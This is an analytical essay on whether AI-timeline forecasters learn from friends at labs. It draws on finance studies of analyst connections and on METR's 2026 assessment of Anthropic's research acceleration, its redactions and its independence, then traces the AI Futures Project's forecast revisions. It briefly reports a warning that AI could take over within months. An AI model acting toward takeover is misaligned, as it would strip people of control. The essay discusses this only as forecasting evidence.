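If forecasters expected their estimates only to rise, they should have chosen higher ones already. When rises and falls of the same size are equally likely, the chance of five rises in a row is 1 in 32. Such a run can happen because AI did better than expected five times, but it would also happen if a forecaster kept raising an estimate to match friends who were growing more alarmed.

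The main obstacle is that some reasons for forecasts are secret, as Jessica Taylor complained. Forecasters could write their reasons down and give a sealed, dated copy to someone trustworthy, to be opened after the lab publishes the facts. That would stop them from finding a better reason afterwards, though few would leave such a record if a friend had broken a promise of secrecy by telling them.

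### Disclosure

Until 2000, US companies could give important news to selected analysts and large investors before everyone else. Regulation Fair Disclosure (Reg FD), which took effect on 23 October 2000, required companies to tell all investors at the same time. If analysts had been getting early news from friends in management, those friendships should have improved their accuracy less after the rule. The rule should have made little difference to their accuracy if the friends had passed on only optimism.

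Cohen, Frazzini and Malloy (2010), in *Sell‐Side School Ties*, used the rule to test connections between analysts and the companies they covered. They counted an analyst as connected to a company if the analyst had attended the same university as one of its senior managers or directors. From 1993 to 2006, the shares that connected analysts recommended returned up to 6.6% a year more than the shares that unconnected analysts recommended.

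| Analyst's connection | Extra return per year before Reg FD | Extra return per year after Reg FD |
|---|---|---|
| Senior management | 9.36% | About 3%, statistically indistinguishable from zero |
| Senior management or the board | 8.16% | Under 2%, statistically indistinguishable from zero |

The evidence that connections brought higher returns before the rule is strong, but the evidence that this advantage shrank afterwards is a bit weaker than it looks in the table. For connections to senior management, Cohen and colleagues report a t-statistic (the size of an effect divided by its uncertainty) of 1.73 for the fall in raw returns, just below the usual threshold of about 2. For the broader group, it is 2.38.

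Attending a better university doesn't seem to explain the result, because the extra return was significant for both Ivy League graduates and other analysts, though it was larger for the Ivy League graduates. The average analyst had a connection to about 18% of the companies they covered, and this hardly changed after 2000, so the analysts had not just changed which companies they covered.

Britain did not change its rules on selective disclosure during the period, and the advantage lasted there. IR Impact's *How social networks affect analyst recommendations* (2010) put the British advantage at 24% a year and quoted Lauren Cohen as saying that Reg FD had "basically squashed the information being transferred through this connection" in the US. The British comparison supports Cohen's explanation, but the 24% figure is probably imprecise because the sample averaged only 26 analysts a year.

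Connected analysts had no clear advantage when they recommended selling. Perhaps executives told old classmates good news more readily than bad. If lab staff do the same, even true inside information could make forecasters too optimistic.

Bernile, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *Has Local Informational Advantage Disappeared?*, re-examined Malloy's finding about nearby analysts. Local analysts were more accurate than others before 2000, but afterwards their advantage was negligible at most. Reg FD may not be the only cause. The share of Americans using the internet rose from 36% to 62% between the end of 1999 and 2003, and in 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which tightened the rules on company accounts.

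Large investors kept a short-term advantage in trading shares of nearby companies. By the end of the quarter in which they traded, the local shares they bought had outperformed the local shares they sold by 0.21 to 0.34 percentage points, after costs and adjustments for risk. Their trades in distant companies produced no significant gain. Bernile and colleagues concluded that better public information had made the local advantage briefer but had not eliminated it.

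One test is to see whose forecasts change after a lab publishes its data. If forecasters with no ties to the lab move their forecasts towards those of forecasters close to it, the close forecasters probably knew something the others didn't. If the gap between the two groups stays as wide once everyone has the same data, missing data probably didn't cause it.

### When careers reward optimism

The five tests concern what forecasters know and hear, but their employers can influence them too. Hong and Kubik (2003), in *Analyzing the Analysts*, followed about 12,000 analysts at some 600 US brokerages from 1983 to 2000. They ranked analysts by their accuracy relative to others covering the same companies, and by how often their forecasts exceeded the others' average. They also recorded who moved into or out of the ten most prestigious brokerages.

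The most accurate tenth of analysts were 41% more likely than others to move up, and the least accurate tenth were 52% less likely. But among equally accurate analysts, the most optimistic tenth were 90% more likely to move up and 38% less likely to move down. Only about 2.7% of eligible analysts moved up each year, so a 90% increase means a chance of only about 5%. During the stock boom of 1996 to 2000, accuracy mattered less than before, and there was weaker evidence that optimism mattered more.

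Brokerages had a motive to reward optimism, because optimistic forecasts help sell shares. But Hong and Kubik could not randomly assign optimism to analysts, so the optimists may have had some other quality that brokerages liked. An AI version of the study would compare people with equally good forecasting records and see whether those who predicted earlier dates got better jobs and larger grants.

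Inexperienced analysts also had a reason to stay close to the consensus. Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs over bold forecasts, even after accounting for accuracy. In a community where most people expect AI soon, predicting that it will arrive late is a bold forecast in this sense.

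A forecaster's reputation can't replace a track record as evidence of accuracy. Before Reg FD, analysts with more school connections were more likely to make a magazine's annual list of "All-Stars", but Cohen and colleagues found that the All-Stars' buy and sell recommendations did no better than other analysts'.

Bias can help an analyst get information. Ke and Yu (2006) concluded that some analysts slanted their forecasts to please a company's managers, who then gave them better access to private information. Likewise, a forecaster who keeps friends at a lab by sharing their outlook might predict next year's models very well but still expect superhuman AI much too early.

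Readers can correct for a consistent bias if they know its size. *Are All Experts Equally Good?* (2018), another study of analysts' earnings forecasts, found that individual bias accounted for much of the difference in their accuracy. Without that bias, knowing who the better analysts were would have improved predictions by only a few percentage points. If AI forecasters are similar, learning how many years too early a forecaster's predictions usually are could be more useful than learning whom they know.

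### Where the comparison with finance fails

Companies announce earnings repeatedly, and Hong and Kubik had data on 8,441 companies. AI will surpass the best human researchers at most once, so everyone who gave an early date will look right or wrong together, whatever their reasons. There are also far fewer well-known AI forecasters than stock analysts, and many of these forecasters rely on the same sources.

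AI timelines have no market price. Cohen, Frazzini and Malloy chose the stock market for their study of fund managers partly because private information eventually shows up in share prices. This lets researchers measure whether an investor knew something that share prices did not yet reflect. Forecasting websites publish crowd averages for some AI questions, but the crowd has usually read the well-known forecasters, so its average is not an independent baseline.

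School connections are also more useful for this kind of test than friendships in Berkeley, because an analyst's opinion of a company can't have caused them. Analysts went to university long before they recommended the company's shares. Many AI forecasters, however, met their friends at the labs because they already expected powerful AI.

Researchers can check forecasts against more outcomes by asking about things that will be settled within a year, such as benchmark scores, release dates and company revenue. But success on those questions doesn't guarantee good judgement about 2035. *Experts' earning forecasts* found that analysts were too optimistic on average, that this bias grew during the internet bubble, and that it shrank as each earnings announcement approached and better information came in. Analysts who were nearly unbiased about the next quarter could still be far too optimistic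 about the next year.

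## What METR saw inside Anthropic in 2026

Outsiders can also get inside information through contracted access instead of friendships. According to METR's *Progress Report March* (2026), METR had access to four labs' most capable internal models during a pilot early in 2026. That summer it studied whether Anthropic's research was speeding up and how much of any speedup came from AI, which matters more for timelines.

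METR staff worked on the assessment at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and included about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff. METR published the assessment on 5 November, shortly before Anthropic went public.

### What Anthropic let METR see

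Anthropic gave METR measures of pretraining and reinforcement learning, figures on training compute, and benchmark scores for unreleased models. METR also saw the company's own analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work, and its forecasts for a future model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's full list. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI.)

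METR also learned the date each model became available to most Anthropic employees. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, considers these dates among the most useful in the assessment because they put models that Anthropic never released on the same timeline as the ones it did. Public launch dates don't show when a model started helping with research inside the company.

METR worked from records and interviews. It did not ask to use the unreleased models and was not given the chance. Anthropic could decline individual requests. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion about it.

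The interviews could also spread optimism. METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training, but that Anthropic's researchers had described "signs of life" suggesting it soon might. A forecaster might hear the same kind of judgement from a friend. METR could compare the researchers' judgement with internal data, which readers mostly can't do.

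### How METR arrived at "twice as fast"

METR estimated Anthropic's research acceleration, meaning how much faster its models were improving than they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

| What METR estimated | Result | How it got there |
|---|---|---|
| Overall research acceleration on well-specified tasks | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised METR | Judgement based on all the evidence, including evidence it could not publish |
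| Growth of Anthropic's capability index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) | Main analysis of benchmark scores |
| The same, with other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times | Alternative analyses of the scores |
| The same, with all developers' models included | 1.4 times | A wider set of models |
| Share of the current acceleration due to AI | About 80% | Judgement, with substantial uncertainty |

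The index, AECI, is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. METR compared how fast the scores had risen before and after October 2025:

acceleration of the index = rate of increase since October 2025 ÷ rate of increase before

If the index had been rising by 10 points a year, an acceleration of 1.9 would mean it was now rising by 19 points a year. Anthropic would be making almost as much progress in one year as it used to make in two.

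The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty about which models to include or about the scale itself. The scale is a problem for any test that mixes easy and hard questions. A student who goes from 85% to 95% on an exam may have improved more or less than one who goes from 50% to 60%, depending on how hard the last few questions were, so an index has to make some assumption about difficulty. Brinsa reports that when METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty was distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The benchmarks were also becoming saturated. Models had solved most of the tasks, so the scores were less useful for telling strong models apart.

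METR offered two explanations for why the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would be less of a problem for the 1.9 estimate. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also have exaggerated the acceleration.

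METR's private access made a measurable difference. Mowshowitz notes that an estimate in Anthropic's documentation for a Haiku model had been about 1.7, and that adding recent internal models raised it to about 1.9, a small change well within the uncertainty. The extra models also helped METR judge whether progress had become faster or had only jumped once. The released models alone left open the possibility that Claude Mythos was a single leap and that progress had then returned to its old speed. The newer internal models made that explanation less likely.

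Most of the METR team estimated that Anthropic's progress had become "about twice" as fast. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which a computer can grade, and METR was unsure how well it applied to messier work. A forecaster should therefore be more confident that Anthropic's progress had sped up than that its pace had doubled.

### How much of the speedup came from AI

The 80% estimate is much less certain than the speedup itself. On a simple reading, if the rate of progress doubled, AI accounts for 80% of the increase and would have raised the rate to 1.8 times the old one on its own.

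METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It thought that factors besides AI had probably mattered a lot in late 2025, but that by October 2026 most of the acceleration came from AI. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the causes. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

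In informal Slack polls, employees voted with emoji on how much faster the best internal model made them at their own work, and the average answer was about 12 times. METR reasonably treated this as very loose evidence, since people in its earlier studies had often overestimated how much AI helped them. Even if the employees were right, their research as a whole would speed up by less than that, because they would still have to wait for experiments to run.

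Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, argued that a figure of about that size was plausible. Her calculation goes roughly as follows:

1. AI capabilities improve through more training compute and through better software. If training compute is not growing any faster, software has to provide all of the extra progress. For example, if compute used to provide a third of the progress, software must now improve (2 − 1/3) ÷ (2/3) = 2.5 times as fast. Cotra's own range was about 2.5 to 3, which she widened to 2 to 3 because the size and cause of the speedup were uncertain.
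2. Better software takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of the software speedup, which is 4 to 9 times.
3. Ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so after several months of fast progress the boost has to be larger still, perhaps about 10 times.

Cotra was surprised by how well this matched the staff's answer of 12. But she called her estimate very uncertain, and with a range this wide, poll answers of 6 or 15 would also have seemed to fit. The calculation also starts from METR's conclusion that AI had doubled progress, so it can't confirm that conclusion.

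Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, used a similar model to argue that AI's share was below 50%. METR had ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for *training*, but labs also use computing power to test ideas. If AI let Anthropic's researchers produce more ideas, the company had a strong incentive to buy more computing power to test them. Tadepalli's main example uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt:

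software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Suppose AI doubles the effective amount of labour, and the company doubles its research compute to match. Software progress then becomes twice as fast. If only labour had doubled, progress would have been 2^0.55, or about 1.46, times as fast, so AI's direct effect accounts for slightly less than half of the increase.

Tadepalli's argument depends on what Anthropic had an incentive to do, and outsiders can't check how much research compute it added. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as "due to AI". If Anthropic bought the extra compute because AI had made its researchers faster, one could reasonably credit AI with the whole increase. The distinction still matters for forecasts, because a speedup that needs ever more research compute will slow if the lab can't get it.

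Greenblatt also helped Cotra with her modelling, so these two opposing arguments owe something to the same person.

### What Anthropic removed

The agreement let Anthropic redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on the missing material. Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check and said many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

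METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Bot Mutiny lists the hidden items as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The bottleneck details may be the most important omission for timelines. METR found no bottleneck, such as a shortage of data or computing power, that would clearly stop Anthropic's progress from accelerating further. Readers can't see the analysis behind this conclusion, so they can't judge whether METR overlooked something. They also can't see its reasons for attributing most of the current speedup to AI.

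Mowshowitz read METR as implying that the redacted evidence made a stronger case than the public evidence. METR itself was more cautious, writing that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to put it together. METR had already used this evidence to reach its estimate of about 2 times, so a reader who raises the estimate because of the redactions counts the same evidence twice.

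The redactions also limit what METR's own staff know. Cotra had not seen the unredacted report when she wrote about it. Six weeks earlier, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, she had argued that nobody could develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement. METR now had to ask the public to trust that kind of judgement, and it admitted that readers had to depend on it "much more than would be ideal".

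### Anthropic's public and private accounts

In May 2026 METR also reviewed part of a public Risk Report from February, in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Some of the evidence came from a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model, but Anthropic had misreported the results by counting one missing answer as a negative one.

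This was only one answer, but METR also criticised the survey's small sample, its framing and its coarse questions. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone. But it accepted the conclusion because its own tests had suggested that the model could not do research in key fields, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating any of those fields.

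METR then published two versions of its review and recommended the first to readers. The first covered the report as METR had originally received it, and the second anticipated Anthropic's corrections. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR notes that Anthropic's report relied substantially on non-public evidence. METR had seen some of that evidence through other work but did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

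The next Risk Report, in August, allows a direct comparison between what a lab tells the public and what it tells an evaluator. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

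The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial as a measurement, but Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at 2. The policy's test is how current progress compares with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and whether the increase is plausibly due to AI. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Chan and Huamani reported that METR also said the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

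In this case, Anthropic's public account was less dramatic than its private one. A lab may want investors to hear about fast progress, but it also has reason not to announce that it has crossed a safety threshold. In August, someone whose friend had read the private report could have had a small but real advantage over the public. It would have lasted less than three months, because Anthropic reported a speedup of at least 1.5 times in its September documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, and by early November it had written in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

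### How independent METR was

METR kept to its rule against accepting payment from AI companies. Anthropic let it use models for free, and METR used them mostly to analyse data. METR says on its website that the access and model usage it has received from AI companies have supported its research and engineering as well as its evaluations.

Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate, or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the first condition more clearly than the second, since it can't do this kind of work without the labs' cooperation. It has relationships with several labs, so losing one would not end its research, but a lab that heard METR had embarrassed a competitor might hesitate to let it in. METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access.

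The team member who had been in job talks with Anthropic declined its offer. A colleague without that conflict of interest reviewed the team member's work.

Gyges compared METR to an accountant, who would generally have a conflict of interest after living with or dating the people being audited. Gyges argued that the same rule would probably require METR to withdraw from evaluating Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had made a more flattering comparison, to the government supervisors who work inside banks. But METR is at Anthropic by invitation, and a bank can't send its supervisors away when it dislikes their findings.

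Gyges wrote this in September, before the assessment came out, and METR's conduct since counts somewhat against the idea that Anthropic controls it. An evaluator that cared only about keeping its access would probably not have said that Anthropic's public report understated the acceleration, or drawn so much attention to the redactions. The main finding is much weaker evidence of independence, because faster progress supported Amodei's call in September for the industry to slow down and also suited a company about to sell shares.

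METR's earlier expectations are more informative. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration. If so, METR did not simply confirm what it already believed, and its staff had not learned of the acceleration from their friends at the labs. Mowshowitz's secondhand account is weaker evidence than a dated forecast from before the project would be.

### What readers have to take on trust

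Readers can compare the benchmark scores of released models and see how the trend changes when METR adds the internal ones, and how heavily the estimate depends on how the index is built. But they can't test the unreleased models, examine the evidence METR found most persuasive, or find out whether another team would have interpreted it the same way.

More access alone will not solve this for METR. In October Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment and workspace in its offices but kept the right to require redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI platform Hugging Face, said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests mattered as well as access. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) considered the central finding significant despite its limits, but said it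 also raised the question of what meaningful independent evaluation would require.

A second team could study the same internal data without first seeing METR's conclusions. Anthropic already works with other evaluators, including the consulting firm Accenture, but a team with few social ties to Berkeley would be especially useful. If that team also found that progress had roughly doubled, readers would have much less reason to worry that METR had absorbed Anthropic's optimism. Mowshowitz favours a more forceful proposal from the journalist Kelsey Piper, that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Lawmakers could then read the full report even if the public could not.

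## What moved the AI Futures Project's dates

The AI Futures Project moved its forecasts sharply earlier five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic. By then the group had been revising its dates in public for a year and a half, usually with written reasons. Few forecasters this close to the labs have left such a detailed record, so its revisions are a good way to test whether the dates follow evidence or mood (the explanation test) and whether the forecasters learned anything new from newly published lab data (the surprise test).

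The group forecasts several milestones, and comparing a date for one with a date for another can make its views look more erratic than they were. From easiest to hardest, the main ones are:

- **Automated Coder (AC):** a leading lab would sooner lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.
- **Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR):** a lab would sooner rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.
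- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI):** AI is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| Published | Forecast | Old date | New date | Main reasons | Was the evidence public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion (Kokotajlo's median) | 2027 | 2028 | Scattered across online comments | Unclear |
| December 2025 | Full automation of coding (the group's model) | 2027–2028 | 2032 | Better modelling of how AI speeds up AI research | Yes, though many inputs were guesses |
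| April 2026 | AC (medians) | Kokotajlo late 2029, Lifland early 2032 | Kokotajlo mid-2028, Lifland mid-2030 | METR's time horizons; Claude Opus 4.6 | Mostly, plus private talks with lab researchers |
| August 2026 | AC (medians) | Kokotajlo mid-2028, Lifland mid-2030 | Kokotajlo November 2027, Lifland January 2030 | New methods using coding speedups and revenue | Mostly, plus one private estimate |
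| November 2026 | SAR | Kokotajlo 50% before 2029 | Likely in 2027, according to all the authors | METR's assessment of Anthropic | The conclusions were; most of the key evidence was not |

### Later dates in 2025

Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028 while the group was still working on *AI 2027*, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. The group kept the story in 2027 because he still thought that was the single most likely year, and because changing it would have been annoying. His co-authors' medians ranged from the late 2020s to the early 2030s. Later in 2025, Kokotajlo wrote in an online discussion that his median was the end of 2028 and that his timelines had lengthened by about a year over the past year. He found this psychologically pleasant because it had not happened between 2020 and 2024.

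Ryan Greenblatt made a similar move in August 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he cut the chance of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%. He cut the chance by the start of 2033 only from 50% to 45%, so the year's evidence had mostly counted against the fastest scenarios. METR's time horizons had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024, but AI still couldn't complete eight-hour tasks half the time, as Greenblatt had thought it might by then. Anyone could check these figures. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that had contributed to *AI 2027*, still expected a takeoff driven by AI research to take much longer than in the scenario.

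The largest move towards later dates came in December, when *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. Changes to the model contributed more to this shift than new evidence about AI did. The group now assumed that AI would speed up research less before it could do all the coding. The group said that only some of the model's inputs came from data and the rest were intuitive guesses.

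Both forecasters also weighed the model's dates against their own judgment. With Lifland's inputs, the model gave a median of late 2030, and Lifland moved it to mid-2032 to allow for mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data. Kokotajlo felt that AC could not be more than five years away, but decided that his intuition was probably wrong and mostly followed the model. The group knew that Anthropic and OpenAI were talking about 2027 and 2028, and it was moving away from those dates.

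### Earlier dates in 2026

In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead moved their AC medians about a year and a half earlier (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). Their main evidence was METR's improved measure of time horizons and its results for new models. Kokotajlo now thought the horizon was doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5. He also reduced the length of the tasks an AI would have to complete 80% of the time to count as an AC, from three years of human work to one.

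If, for example, AI needed ten more doublings to reach the three-year requirement, they would take 55 months at the old rate and 40 at the new one, so the faster trend would bring the date forward by 15 months. Reducing the requirement to one year would remove another 1.6 doublings, or about six months. METR's public measurements supported the faster trend. The lower requirement was based on how impressive Kokotajlo found Claude Opus 4.6, a model other people could also use but might find less impressive.

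Kokotajlo and colleagues also mentioned two other kinds of evidence. One was a comparison with their own scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by Lifland and Kokotajlo, estimated that progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The other was that some lab researchers they respected kept predicting, publicly and privately, that AI research would be automated sooner than the group expected. The group gave this little weight because many other researchers expected it later. They argued that if nobody at the labs had expected AC by 2029, that would have been a good reason to doubt it, so the fact that some people did had to count slightly in its favour. The argument is sound, but it justifies only a small change, because companies with thousands of employees would include some optimists whether progress was fast or slow.

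By August the group was uneasy about relying so heavily on time horizons, since nobody knew what horizon an AC would need. Lifland and colleagues therefore added methods based on lab revenue and on coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a lab's programmers. Their simplest uplift model assumes that the part of the uplift above 1 grows exponentially:

months until AC = doubling time × log₂[(uplift at AC − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1)]

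Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 now and 20 at AC, with a doubling time of 5 months. That puts AC 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, away, in May 2028. In an April survey, Anthropic's staff had reported an average uplift of 4. With that figure and the surveys' doubling time of about 3.5 months, AC would arrive about nine months after April, in early 2027. So the group discounted the staff's claims enough to put AC more than a year later.

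Kokotajlo also based his figure of 2 on METR's study of programmers, which he took as a lower bound of 1.04, and on Greenblatt's private estimate that AI was speeding up AI research labour by 1.7 times. He got Greenblatt's estimate through a personal connection, but it kept his figure lower.

### Did the dates follow the evidence?

The group does well on the explanation test. The evidence it cited for each revision in 2026 was available before it changed its dates. For example, METR's improved time horizons came out in January and Anthropic's staff survey in April. The dates also moved in both directions.

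The group's shifts in both directions are weaker evidence of independent judgment than they seem, because the mood around the group could have shifted both ways too. GPT-5 disappointed many people and Claude Opus 4.6 impressed them, so someone who followed only their friends' excitement would probably also have lengthened their timelines in 2025 and shortened them in 2026. The December revision is better evidence that the group wasn't simply repeating the labs' optimism, because it came from rethinking a model and moved the group further from what the labs were saying.

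Judgement could still affect the dates a great deal. Someone surrounded by people impressed by a new model might more easily decide that an AC needs a time horizon of only one year. We can't tell from the published reasons whether Kokotajlo would have made the same guess in a town where nobody worked at a lab.

### The surprise in November

Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast, based on METR's figures that the pace had doubled and that AI accounted for 80% of the speedup (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). In August, the chance of a speedup that large by November had been less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, which was the most aggressive. The assumption they had adopted in December 2025, that AI would help research only modestly before it could do all the coding, now looked like a mistake.

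In August, Lifland's median for AC was January 2030, and SAR was supposed to come after AC. In November, Lifland and his co-authors all expected SAR in 2027, so his date for SAR became at least two years earlier in three months. They also gave a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028. All these forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much.

Other well-connected people were surprised too. METR's result implied a far larger effect on researchers than Greenblatt had thought likely. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to make progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast in 2026. This is consistent with the private estimate Kokotajlo had used, although the two estimates are of different quantities. In Greenblatt's formula for software progress, 1.7 times as much labour makes software improve about 1.3 times as fast (1.7^0.55). If software provides two-thirds of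 all progress, AI capabilities then improve only about 1.2 times as fast.

Davidson, who has built his own models of an intelligence explosion, wrote in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that if METR was right, the speedup was much larger than expected. Cotra thought METR's findings pointed to much shorter timelines than most outside researchers, including the *AI 2027* team, had projected.

If friends at Anthropic had been passing on what METR later found, at least some of these people should already have been close to the right answer. Instead, they reacted much as people without friends at the lab would. Their friendships seem to have given them little or no advance knowledge of the fact about the labs that mattered most for timelines that year.

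### Could they have known anyway?

People at the labs may not have had much inside information to pass on until shortly before METR measured the acceleration. One version of the November calculation assumes that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of only 1.2 in May. If that is roughly right, most of the acceleration appeared within six months. Even Anthropic's staff disagreed about its causes, and they couldn't tell friends outside the lab what they hadn't yet worked out themselves.

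The forecasters may also have heard about the speedup and discounted it. They had a crude estimate of it in August, when Kokotajlo saw the staff's average answer of 4 and used 2. He had good reason to, since METR had shown that programmers could badly overestimate how much AI helped them. If friends at Anthropic were saying much the same as the survey, the group would probably have discounted that too. Their surprise therefore suggests that whatever they heard, if anything, wasn't convincing enough to act on.

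Friends at Anthropic could have produced the same result by keeping the company's measurements confidential. A forecaster might also have learned the facts in confidence and kept them out of the August forecast. Outsiders can't rule this out, but there is no evidence of it, and it would mean the forecaster published probabilities they knew to be badly wrong.

Perhaps METR overestimated the speedup and the August forecast was closer to the truth. METR said it would not have been surprised by an overall speedup of 1.3 times. If AI caused 80% of that, AI alone sped up the work about 1.2 times, in the middle of Greenblatt's range. In that case, friends had no dramatic fact to pass on, and the forecasters now trust one heavily redacted source too much.

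A calculation shows how much trust in METR the update requires. Suppose someone fully believed the August model and started with a 4% chance of a speedup of at least 1.7. If METR was six times as likely to report such a result when it was true as when it was false, that person should raise the chance to only 20%. To reach 50%, METR would have to be 24 times as likely to report it when true. The forecasters had never fully trusted their model, which is a fair reason to raise their estimate further, but they also couldn't inspect the evidence that had persuaded METR.

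They did try several ways of turning the result into a date:

| Method | SAR forecast |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent pace of progress in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speedups that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how automated its research is | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
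| Davidson's simple model | Sometime in 2027 |
| Use only the group's simulations that match a 1.7-times speedup | February 2027 |

The six methods agree fairly well, but they are not all independent, because most of them depend on Anthropic's data or METR's reading of it. The earliest date comes from keeping only the small fraction of simulated futures that matched METR's estimate. That estimate was so unlikely under the model that it is also a reason to doubt the model, including the simulations that happened to match. Lifland and colleagues explored why the model had failed, but reached no strong conclusions. They wanted to publish quickly because the matter was urgent, and warned that the post might contain errors, though they thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

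### Had insiders already told everyone?

Mowshowitz was surprised that outsiders were astonished when METR looked inside the labs and agreed with the people working there, who had been "shouting from the rooftops" that what they knew implied short timelines. Mowshowitz argued that anyone who made a major update in November had made a mistake earlier. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) repeats the complaint but warns that some people were now overreacting. Mowshowitz put the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

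The AI Futures Project knew about the alarm at the labs. In late July more than 1,000 frontier-lab employees had signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded on 5 August in *How to pace the US frontier*, with proposals they had spent most of a week on. Eleven days later the group published AC dates that were only slightly earlier than before. If it had simply been absorbing the labs' mood, its dates should have shifted much more.

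Mowshowitz could reply that this was the mistake. A public request to slow down one's own industry is better evidence than excitement over dinner, because it goes against the signatories' financial interests. If such a letter were three times as likely when progress was going to be fast as when it wasn't, a forecaster who gave fast progress a 30% chance should have raised that to 56%. But many staff could have signed because they thought the technology was dangerous at any speed, which would make the letter weaker evidence about dates. A forecaster also couldn't learn from the staff's alarm whether AI is speeding up research by 1.2 times or 1.7.

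Published numbers support Mowshowitz's argument better. In September, Anthropic reported a speedup of at least 1.5 times in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5. This came after the group's August forecast, and some of the November jump may have been a delayed response to it. Mowshowitz's claim that he had already made the major updates is harder to check, because it appeared after METR's findings. But if he was right that the public signs were sufficient, forecasters could have relied on the company's documents and the open letter without having friends at Anthropic.

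### How others reacted

Many people shortened their timelines within two weeks of METR's assessment. Mowshowitz reports that Paul Christiano warned that AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, extended Anthropic's automation figures and concluded that AI research might be nearly fully automated by the end of 2027.

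These were all reactions to the same assessment, so they don't confirm it. Some of the people reacting also helped one another. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Greenblatt had commented on Cotra's article before she published it, and the AI Futures Project then used one of Davidson's models.

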